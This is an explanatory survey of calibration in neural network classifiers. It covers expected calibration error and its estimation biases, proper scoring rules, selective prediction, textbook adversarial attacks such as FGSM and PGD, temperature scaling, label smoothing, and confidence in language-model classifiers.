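# Calibration and uncertainty in learned classifiers, and their link to adversarial robustness

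## What do confidence, calibration and adversarial attack mean?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an email, to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which chain together many simple arithmetic operations. Training on labelled examples sets their adjustable numbers, called weights. Besides a label, such a network usually outputs a probability for every class, and people use these probabilities to make decisions. A clinic might let software handle scans with a high top probability and pass the rest to a radiologist, which works only if labels with high probabilities are usually correct.

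Research on calibration compares the probabilities a classifier assigns to its labels with how often those labels turn out to be right, a practice machine learning adopted from weather forecasting. Research on adversarial robustness studies what happens when someone deliberately alters an input, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier fail. The two fields developed separate measures, and studying how closely the fields are connected requires both sets.

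### From raw scores to probabilities

The last layer of a classification network produces one raw score per class, a logit, which can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Take three classes, cat, dog and fox, with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted label is "cat", and the confidence, meaning the probability that the classifier assigns to the label it predicts, is 0.67. Now double the logits to 4, 2 and 0. The label stays the same and the confidence jumps to 0.87. A network can therefore have the classes in the right order and still be far off on the probabilities. (Temperature scaling, a popular repair, works on exactly this freedom: it divides all the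 logits by one fitted number.)

Nothing in the formula makes the outputs probabilities *of* anything. They are positive and they sum to one. If they deserve the name, training has to earn it, and the usual training loss gives some reason for hope. Cross-entropy charges the network $-\log p_y$ on each example, where $p_y$ is the probability it gave to the correct class $y$. Fix an input $x$ and suppose the true class probabilities there are $q_1, \dots, q_K$. The expected loss at $x$ splits in two:

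$$-\sum_k q_k \log p_k = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k + \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

The first sum does not depend on the network. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $p = q$. So if training could choose any function and minimise the true expected loss, the network would output the true class probabilities. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss et al., 2017) cites this as a standard result.

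Suppose 80% of the images that look a certain way are cats and the rest are dogs. A classifier that assigns 0.8 to "cat" for these images has an average log loss of 0.50. Assigning 0.95 raises the average to 0.64, because the loss on each dog is much larger, and assigning 0.6 raises it to 0.59.

Real training meets neither of the guarantee's two conditions. A network of fixed size can't represent every function, and it is trained on a finite sample instead of the true distribution. Each image typically appears in that sample once, with one label, so the best possible fit assigns probability 1 to every recorded label. How much harm this does has to be measured by experiment.

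### Calibration, and why it is hard to measure

A classifier is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. Writing $\hat Y$ for the predicted label and $\hat P$ for the confidence, Guo and colleagues' definition is

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1].$$

If a classifier is calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with confidence 0.8 should be right. Calibration is a property of a group of predictions, so one wrong prediction at 0.8 doesn't show that the classifier is miscalibrated. It also depends on the source of the data, so a network can be calibrated on one hospital's scans and badly miscalibrated on another's.

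The definition covers only the top label. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that outputs 50% for a benign tumour, 10% for an aggressive cancer and 40% for a long list of other conditions. A doctor cares whether the 10% is right, but top-label calibration doesn't measure that. Stricter definitions cover every class, or the whole vector of probabilities at once. Most experiments still use the top-label version, as *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) notes when adopting it.

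The oldest check is to sort predictions into bands by confidence and count how often those in each band came true. A weather table from 1920 groups 123 rain forecasts this way. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, or 53%. A reliability diagram plots the same comparison, with confidence on the horizontal axis and observed accuracy on the vertical. Under perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. The plain diagram doesn't show how many predictions each band holds, so a large gap between a point and the diagonal may be based on only a few cases.

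Expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. Sort $n$ predictions into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here is a small test set of 100 predictions, which will be useful several times over.

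| Predictions | Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. On average, confidence and accuracy differ by eight percentage points, and here confidence is too high in both groups.

The formula gives an estimate of the calibration error that depends on the bins. Wide bins can hide error because gaps of opposite sign cancel inside them. If 30 of the 40 less confident predictions in the table were right, that group would be underconfident by 0.05, and the ECE with two bins would still be 0.08. With all 100 predictions in a single bin, average confidence would be 0.85 and accuracy 0.81, so the ECE would fall to 0.04. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A model assigns probability 1/4 to half of its inputs and 3/4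 to the other half, while the outcome is always a fair coin flip. Every prediction is off by 1/4, but the estimated error with a single bin is zero.

Kumar and colleagues proved that this is general. With unlimited data, binning can only understate the true calibration error, and for any choice of bins there are data on which a model with continuous outputs looks perfectly calibrated but has a true error of at least 0.49. They also tested an already recalibrated network on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. Its calibration error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

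With finite data, using more bins creates the opposite problem: each bin holds fewer predictions, and ECE comes out too high. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model puts 20 predictions into a bin at confidence 0.8. The observed accuracy will miss 0.8 by about 0.07 on average through luck alone, and because ECE takes absolute values, the misses add up instead of cancelling. With 2,000 predictions in the bin, the typical miss is 0.007. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with confidences distributed like those of a real image network. In samples of 200, the usual 15-bin estimate was systematically large, although the true error was zero. They found that the least biased number of bins grows with the sample, and that bins holding equal numbers of predictions do better than bins of equal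 width. The bias can also change which recalibration method looks best. When they compared three methods on ten trained networks, ordinary ECE agreed with their reference answer for three networks, and a less biased estimator agreed for seven.

Better estimators exist, but *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a theorem that no method can estimate the squared version of ECE reliably without assumptions about the data. For a model whose outputs cover an interval around 0.5, any estimator is off by at least 0.125 on average for some distribution, however large the sample. In these distributions the error flips erratically between neighbouring confidence values, which probably doesn't happen with ordinary classifiers. Chatterjee and Barber's own measure relies on the error not behaving this way. They sort the predictions by probability, multiply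 each one's residual (outcome minus predicted probability) by its neighbour's, and average the products. Averaging cancels independent noise in the two residuals but keeps any bias they share.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) took 176 two-class models for tabular data and redrew the labels from known probabilities, so that estimates could be compared with the true calibration error. The median true error was only 0.012. Most of the estimators that fit their bins or curves on the same data they evaluate overestimated the error on 69 to 98% of the draws. Variants of the paper's own method, which learns a correction on one part of the data and scores it on another, overestimated it on 13 to 34%. A reported ECE of 0.02 against 0.01, from papers with different bins or sample sizes, is therefore almost no evidence that one model is better calibrated. A jump from 0.03 to 0.2 on thousands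 of images is stronger evidence, since neither kind of bias is likely to produce it.

### Proper scores, and the useless calibrated forecast

A classifier can have low ECE without being able to tell the classes apart. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that outputs 0.5 for every image in a collection of half dogs and half cats. It is perfectly calibrated because exactly half the images are dogs, but it can't distinguish dogs from cats. Predicting the base rate for every case is calibrated whatever that rate is. For example, if 10% of patients have a disease, assigning 0.1 to every patient is calibrated. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, observe that such forecasts "are calibrated by construction, but often lack sharpness", where sharpness means how concentrated the predicted probabilities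 are. In their view, a good forecaster should be as sharp as possible while staying calibrated.

A scoring rule grades a probability against what happened. It is proper if reporting the true probabilities gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if nothing else does equally well. Cross-entropy is strictly proper, by the argument about the Kullback–Leibler divergence above. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. One example is the absolute error $|p - y|$, where $p$ is the forecast probability of an event and $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.8, the expected penalty is $0.8(1-p) + 0.2p = 0.8 - 0.6p$, which is smallest at $p = 1$, so the rule rewards overconfidence.

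Squaring the error repairs this. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

For a single event with true probability $q$, Hoessly (2025), in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, works out the expected score as $p^2 - 2pq + q$, which rearranges to $(p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$. The first term is the price of a wrong probability. The second is noise in the outcome itself, or aleatoric uncertainty, and no forecaster can remove it. (Epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right, appears nowhere in the formula.)

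With more than two classes, one version of the score adds up the squared differences over all of them. The top-label version that Emde and colleagues use compares the confidence with 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. Applied to the 100 predictions in the table, it gives 0.1745. The score then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,(\mathrm{conf}_m - \mathrm{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{calibration}} + \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\mathrm{acc}_m(1-\mathrm{acc}_m)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

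The split is exact when all the predictions in a group share one confidence, as they do here. Calibration contributes 0.6 × 0.10² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.007, and refinement contributes 0.6 × 0.85 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.1675. Refinement is small when the confidence separates good predictions from bad ones, so that each group is nearly all right or nearly all wrong. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives an older three-term form, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy. In this form, refinement is the base-rate variance, here 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.1771, minus a "resolution" term, here 0.0096, which measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy of 0.77. A forecaster who always gives the base rate has perfect calibration and zero resolution, so their ECE is zero but their proper score includes the full 0.1771 penalty.

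An average gap of eight points, which most people would call poor calibration, accounts for only 4% of the Brier score, and refinement accounts for the rest. A low Brier score is therefore weak evidence of good calibration, and Hoessly lists the belief that a low score means good calibration as a common mistake. Comparing scores across data sets is even more misleading. In one of Hoessly's simulated medical settings, perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.168. In another, predictions with 0.1 added to every probability scored much better, at 0.064, only because most outcomes were easy to foresee.

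### Answering only some of the time

Confidence is most useful for deciding when a classifier should not answer. In selective prediction, a classifier answers when a score passes a threshold and abstains otherwise. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) trace this "reject option" to work by Chow in 1957. Two numbers describe a selective classifier's performance: coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

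In the table, answering everything gives a coverage of 100% and a risk of 23%. Answering only at confidence 0.95 gives 60% and 15%. Sweeping the threshold from strict to lax traces out the risk-coverage curve, and a user can then pick a point on it in either direction. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) sets out both: fix a tolerable risk and maximise coverage, or fix the coverage and minimise risk. An early demonstration on deep networks came from Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. On ImageNet they guaranteed an error of 2%, with probability 99.9%, while still answering almost 60% of the test images. (An error there meant that the correct class was missing from the network's five best guesses.)

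Researchers often compare whole curves by the area under them. *ShiftGuard* (2026) computes this area by accepting predictions one at a time, most trusted first, and averaging the error rate over all the steps. A lower area is better. If one of four predictions is wrong, the accuracy is 75% regardless of their order, but the area depends on where the wrong one falls. If it comes third, the running error rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which average 0.15. If it comes last, the average drops to 0.06.

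AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the other common measure of ranking. It equals the chance that a score ranks a random positive above a random negative, so random guessing gets 50% and perfect separation gets 100%. When the task is to detect errors, the wrong predictions are the positives and the score is some measure of doubt, such as one minus the confidence. For the 100 predictions in the table, the AUROC is 64%, with ties counting half.

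Calibration can improve without any change in ranking. Changing the confidences 0.95 and 0.70 in the table to 0.85 and 0.65 lowers the ECE from 0.08 to zero. The AUROC stays at 64% and the risk-coverage curve doesn't change, because the predictions keep the same order. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) reports a similar result for trained networks: temperature scaling improved ECE on several image collections but did nothing to close the gap to an ideal risk-coverage curve. Averaging several separately trained networks helped with both, since it changed which predictions ranked highest. "Better uncertainty" can therefore mean at least two things, better calibration or better ranking, and a result about one doesn't establish the other.

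### Inputs that an attacker has altered

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make, under a stated measure of distance. For an image $x$ and a change $\delta$, the condition is $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$. The most common choice in image experiments is $p = \infty$, which limits the change to each colour value. A budget of 8/255 lets each value, on the usual scale from 0 to 255, move up or down by up to 8. With $p = 2$, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an attacker may alter a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. On a 32-by-32 colour image, which has 3,072 values, changing every value by the full 8/255 gives a Euclidean length of about 1.7, with values scaled from 0 to 1. The same $\varepsilon$ therefore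 allows different changes under different distances, and a robustness figure means little unless both are reported.

Finding such a change is an optimisation problem, and the tools for it come from training itself. Training computes how the loss responds to each weight and moves the weights to *lower* it. An attacker computes how the loss responds to each pixel and moves the pixels to *raise* it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

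$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x), y)\bigr)$$

The attack changes every pixel by the full $\ell_\infty$ budget, in whichever direction increases the loss $L$. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other attack within that budget could increase it more.

A simple linear model shows why tiny changes can have a large effect. Suppose a two-class model multiplies each of 3,072 pixel values, scaled from 0 to 1, by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05 and sums the results. If the sum is 3 in favour of the correct class, the softmax gives that class a probability of 0.95. An attacker then shifts every pixel by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the sum. This lowers it by 3,072 × 0.05 × 8/255, or about 4.8, to −1.8. The model now gives the wrong class a probability of 0.86, although no pixel has changed by more than about 3% of its range. Each change has a negligible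 effect, but thousands of them add up because they all move the sum in the same direction. Random noise of the same size would mostly cancel out.

Deep networks are not linear, so one big step can overshoot. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many small ones:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\Bigl(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(f(x_t), y)\bigr)\Bigr)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than the budget, and the gradient is computed afresh at each new point. The projection $\Pi$ brings the image back whenever it strays outside the budget. For the $\infty$ distance that just means clipping any pixel that has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value. Attackers usually begin at a random point inside the budget and repeat the run from several starts, keeping the worst result. (The name is a little unfortunate, since the attack climbs the loss.)

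The attacker chooses the loss in these formulas. Cross-entropy on the true label pushes the classifier towards misclassification, but with a different loss the same loop can raise or lower confidence without changing the predicted label. Emde and colleagues study attacks of this second kind.

Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a classifier still gets right under attack. Measuring it with PGD gives an upper bound on the true value. A successful attack proves that a harmful change exists, but a failed one may only mean that the search used too few steps, a badly chosen loss or uninformative gradients. Ruling out harmful changes that the attack missed requires a certificate, which is a proof that the output stays within stated limits for every change inside the budget.

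Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute exact gradients. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be full probabilities or only a label. They can estimate gradients from many queries, or build adversarial examples on a substitute network, since such examples often transfer to the target.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and aims to defeat it. An attack can have full access to the weights without being adaptive. Suppose a system rejects any input on which its confidence falls below 0.9. Plain white-box PGD, which only tries to change the label, may produce many mistakes at confidence 0.6, but the filter will catch them and the defence will look excellent. An adaptive attacker adds the filter to the objective and searches for a wrong label at confidence 0.95. The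 robust accuracy that remains after this adaptive search is the number worth reporting. Adaptive testing is especially important for defences built on uncertainty, because the uncertainty score is itself a function of the input, and an attacker can usually optimise it too.

The most direct defence is to train on attacked inputs. Adversarial training replaces the ordinary objective with a min-max problem over the weights $\theta$:

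$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\bigl(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The inner maximisation searches for the change to each training example that most increases the loss, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the changed examples. In practice, the inner maximisation is a short run of PGD on every batch. With ten attack steps, each update takes roughly eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. The label $y$ stays fixed, which assumes that no change within the budget alters what the image shows.

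The earlier argument about cross-entropy does not hold for this objective. That argument treated each input $x$ separately, and the best output at $x$ was the true class probability there. Under the min-max objective, the output at one point also affects the loss of every training example within distance $\varepsilon$ of it, so the best function has to compromise between neighbouring points. So even with unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, there is no general reason to expect an adversarially trained network to recover the true class probabilities. It might be better or worse calibrated than an ordinary network, and we can only find out by measuring.

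### Data that differ from the training set

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a source other than the training distribution, and can arise without an attacker. The term covers two situations that call for opposite behaviour from the classifier.

In one case, familiar classes change their appearance. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs in sharp daytime photographs may be given blurred photographs, night shots or drawings. Each input still has a correct label, which the classifier should predict, so accuracy and ECE are still meaningful. Ideally, as the images get worse, confidence falls as much as accuracy does.

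In the other case, the input belongs to a class that the network never saw. If the cat-and-dog network is shown a lorry, neither of its answers is correct, and it should abstain. But the softmax still distributes a total probability of one over the classes it has, so with two classes the confidence can't drop below 0.5. Researchers can't compare confidence with accuracy on these inputs, so they use ranking measures instead. They mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs, treat the unfamiliar ones as positives, and report the AUROC of a score that should be higher for unfamiliar inputs. A method can do well on blurred cats and still fail on lorries. It can also score well on detection while rejecting blurred cats that it would have classified correctly.

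A less obvious kind of shift changes how common each class is but not what its members look like. For example, a diagnostic model calibrated at a clinic where half the patients are ill might give one patient a 0.8 probability of illness, or odds of 4 to 1. In a population where 10% are ill, the odds for the same scan are nine times lower, so the correct probability is 0.31, but the model still outputs 0.8. A simple formula restores calibration once the new base rate is known, but no such formula exists for blur or unseen classes.

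Adversarial examples, like inputs whose appearance has changed, still have a correct label. Fog doesn't depend on the network's weights, so a test on a large sample of foggy images gives a fair estimate of performance in fog. An attacker, however, picks the input after looking at the classifier and changes the attack if the classifier changes, so average performance on past attacks is a poor guide to performance on the next one.

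## Why are trained networks miscalibrated, and what corrects it?

Many networks are more confident than they are accurate, even on test data with no distribution shift or adversarial attack. Much of the reason is that training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by raising the network's confidence, even after the network has learned to classify its training set.

In the earlier example with logits 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and fox, doubling the logits raised the confidence without changing the label. If the input is a training photograph of a cat, doubling also lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14, and tripling lowers it to 0.05. So once the network classifies every training example correctly, training can keep reducing the loss by enlarging the weights. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) shows formally that if a model can classify its training data without error,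 no finite weights minimise cross-entropy, and the weights grow without limit as the loss approaches zero.

The network still makes mistakes on new data, and large logits increase the loss from each one. Suppose a two-class network correctly classifies all its training images and 90% of test images, and every prediction has the same margin (the gap between the two logits).

| Margin | Confidence | Training loss | Test loss | Test accuracy |
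|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 90% |
| 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.51 | 90% |

The test loss is lowest where confidence equals accuracy, but the training loss keeps falling past that point.

Guo and colleagues saw this happen when they trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. In a ResNet, each block of layers adds its output to its input. Late in training, the test loss rose while the test error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping at the lowest test loss would have given better probabilities but less accurate labels, so anyone training for accuracy had a reason to continue.

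They also found that calibration got worse with deeper and wider networks, with batch normalisation (which rescales the values passing between layers), and with less weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They didn't claim that any of these was the cause. The weight-decay result fits the account above best, because the penalty directly opposes the growth of the weights. Calibration kept improving as they strengthened the penalty well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

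### Platt scaling and temperature scaling

If the main fault is that the logits are too large, shrinking them should help. Platt scaling, an older method for two-class models, takes the model's single score $z$ and fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$q = \sigma(az + b), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Temperature scaling drops the offset and applies one positive number $T$ to all $K$ logits:

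$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. The network's weights stay fixed, and $T$ is the value that minimises cross-entropy on held-out validation data. Fitting it on the training set would be useless, since a network that gets every training example right would have its lowest loss as $T$ approaches zero.

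Suppose a two-class network is tested on 1,000 validation images. Half have a margin of 6, and the network gets 95% of them right. The other half have a margin of 2, and it gets 73% right. The raw confidences are 0.998 and 0.88, so the ECE is about 0.10. Fitting a single temperature to all the images gives a value very close to 2, which reduces the margins to 3 and 1 and the confidences to 0.953 and 0.731, closely matching the accuracy in both groups.

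It worked because both groups were overconfident by the same factor. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the fit satisfies only one equation,

$$\sum_i m_i \bigl(\sigma(m_i/T) - c_i\bigr) = 0,$$

where $m_i$ is the margin and $c_i$ is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in this sum. If the network had got only 60% of the low-margin images right, the best temperature would be about 2.5 and the confidences 0.92 and 0.69. That leaves one group slightly underconfident and the other still overconfident, with an ECE of 0.06.

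Real networks in 2017 mostly resembled the easy case. These are some of the ECE figures that Guo and colleagues reported, with 15 bins:

| Network | Data | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.104 | 0.012 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-100 | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.046 | 0.008 |
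| ResNet, 152 layers | ImageNet | 0.055 | 0.019 |
| DenseNet, 161 layers | ImageNet | 0.063 | 0.020 |
| Word-averaging network | 20 Newsgroups | 0.080 | 0.041 |

LeNet is a small design from the 1990s, and DenseNet connects each layer to many later ones. More flexible corrections did no better on the image collections. Separate multipliers for each class came out nearly equal, so they had almost the same effect as a single temperature. A full matrix of multipliers, which has about 10,000 entries for 100 classes, overfitted the 5,000 validation images and raised the ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 0.165 to 0.255.

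Temperature scaling can't change the predicted label, because dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, as *SupportCal* (2026) notes. (Platt scaling can change it, because the offset $b$ moves the score at which the probability crosses one half.) With two classes, temperature scaling can't change how inputs rank by confidence either. The confidence is $\sigma(|z_1 - z_2|/T)$, which increases with the margin $|z_1 - z_2|$ for any $T$. The AUROC for detecting errors and the risk-coverage curve therefore stay the same. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) reports an example from labelling image pixels, where fitted temperatures of 1.19 and 1.35 did not improve the choice of which pixels to pass on for review.

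With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence. An input with logits 10, 9 and 0 has a confidence of 0.73, and one with logits 2, 0 and 0 has 0.79. At $T = 2$ the order reverses, with confidences of 0.62 and 0.58. A higher temperature gives more weight to classes with logits well below the top one, and the second input has two such classes, both 2 below. The temperature isn't fitted to improve the ranking, so any gain in error detection is a by-product.

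### Label smoothing

One can also stop the logits from growing in the first place. Label smoothing replaces the training target, which is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the rest, with

$$\tilde y_k = (1-\lambda)\,y_k + \frac{\lambda}{K}.$$

With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the recorded class and 0.01 for each of the others. The loss on a training example is now smallest when the top logit exceeds each of the others by $\log(0.91/0.01) \approx 4.5$, and a larger gap increases the loss.

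*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019) reported that label smoothing improves calibration. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) disputed the significance of that improvement in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*. They trained the same image network with different amounts of smoothing and tested it on increasingly corrupted ImageNet photographs. Before any correction, the smoothed networks looked best calibrated, but the best amount of smoothing depended on how bad the corruption was. After temperature scaling on clean images, the network trained without smoothing had the lowest ECE at every level of corruption. They argue that smoothing lowers confidence by an amount fixed in advance, so it acts like an unfitted temperature.

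Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) found broadly similar results in a larger comparison, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* They trained 420 models on eight tasks, from mammograms to wildlife photographs, and tested them on shifts such as new scanners and locations. Among uncorrected networks, those trained with label smoothing and a penalty on very concentrated predictions had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks. When the researchers corrected the networks after training, no training loss consistently beat plain cross-entropy. Smoothing is therefore mainly useful where a later correction isn't possible.

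### Newer networks are not all overconfident

The 2017 results suggested that calibration would keep getting worse as networks became larger and more accurate. Minderer and colleagues measured 180 image models from 16 families and found no such trend. Two of the best-calibrated families, the Vision Transformer and the MLP-Mixer, don't use convolutions, the small sliding filters on which ResNets are built. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated but much more accurate. The larger of two Vision Transformers had an error of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while the smaller had an error of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. Pretraining one ResNet on 300 million images instead of 1.3 million didn't change its ECE after temperature scaling, which stayed at 0.0185. The researchers concluded that size and pretraining couldn't fully explain the differences in calibration, and suspected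 the architecture. They also warned that weak trends are unreliable, because the more accurate of their ResNets looked better or worse calibrated depending on the number of bins.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three network designs from the early 2020s (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones on ImageNet, and found that the newer networks were underconfident rather than overconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, while a Vision Transformer had 81.8% and 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer, so it removed more of the error from the network that was initially worse calibrated. The study tested only one trained network per design and did not isolate the cause of the underconfidence. Heavy regularisation is a plausible cause, because the only clearly underconfident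 family in the 2021 study was also the only one trained with label smoothing.

Architecture alone can't be the explanation. On four medical image collections, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated, the reverse of the 2021 pattern. In *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026), a ResNet and a DenseNet, from the families that were overconfident in 2017, were underconfident on chest X-rays and needed temperatures between 0.75 and 0.82. An image model today is probably miscalibrated, but the direction can't be known without measuring it.

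### Language models used as classifiers

A language model can classify a text if the prompt lists the allowed labels. Its confidence can come from the probabilities it assigns to the tokens (words or pieces of words) that spell each label, or from a number it writes when asked how sure it is. Only the token probabilities come from a softmax, and the two measures can disagree.

Theory gives some reason to expect good calibration after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token by minimizing cross-entropy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) derives calibrated answers for models trained this way, provided that the model can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. The derivation doesn't cover models further trained with reinforcement learning, and it predicts that reasoning at length before answering can break calibration. Experiments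 are consistent with this. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that training on human preferences may harm the calibration of token probabilities, and that stated confidence can then be more reliable. But *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier tests of preference-trained models always used the chat format, so they could not separate the effect of the training from that of the format.

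The method used to extract the probabilities can add its own error. The usual method discards every token that isn't part of a label and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. If "positive" had a probability of 0.03 and "negative" 0.01, the confidence in "positive" becomes 0.75, even though 96% of the probability was on other tokens. *The Silent Vote* (2026) identifies this rescaling as a significant source of overconfidence.

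Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, compared the methods on eleven open-weight models and five text datasets with 3 to 151 labels. Scores based on the label tokens separated right answers from wrong ones much better, with an average AUROC of 0.74 to 0.77, against 0.57 to 0.66 for stated confidence and repeated sampling. Yet the best calibration came from asking the model to choose one of five phrases, from "Not at all confident" to "Completely confident". Such answers, like a forecast that always gives the base rate, can be well calibrated but help little in finding errors.

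Published tests of the strongest commercial models mostly use stated confidence on questions, not on classification tasks. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for random guessing at a stated 25%, and the worst scored 0.367. A perfectly calibrated model can also score worse than 0.1875, since one that is right half the time at a stated 50% scores 0.25. But no calibrated model can score worse than 0.25, so the model at 0.367 was certainly miscalibrated, mostly through overconfidence on questions about spatial reasoning and the exact wording of books. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested later models. GPT-5.6-sol gave a confidence of 90 or more on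 almost every answer, averaging about 98, but was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. Since models released within months of each other differ this much, greater capability has evidently not been enough to fix miscalibration.

### Testing a clean correction on corrupted data

Guo and colleagues (2017) fitted and tested each correction on data from the same source. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) studied what happens when the source changes. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, fitted a temperature on clean validation images, and tested on 80 corrupted versions of each test set, made by applying 16 kinds of damage, such as blur, at five intensities. In a third experiment, they took 37 million online advertising records from the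 company Criteo and replaced categorical entries with random ones at increasing rates.

For small shifts, ECE after temperature scaling stayed low, and it rose significantly as the shift grew. The following quartiles cover all the corrupted versions of each data set, with ECE before and after temperature scaling:

| Data | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.057 → 0.022 | 0.127 → 0.049 | 0.288 → 0.180 |
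| ImageNet | 0.057 → 0.031 | 0.102 → 0.072 | 0.164 → 0.129 |
| Criteo | 0.041 → 0.055 | 0.097 → 0.113 | 0.135 → 0.149 |

On images, then, the correction did not stop working. It removed more than half of the median error on CIFAR-10 and about 30% on ImageNet, but on a quarter of the corrupted CIFAR-10 sets the remaining error was 0.18 or more. On the advertising data it did harm. (Averaging several separately trained networks held up better on both image collections.)

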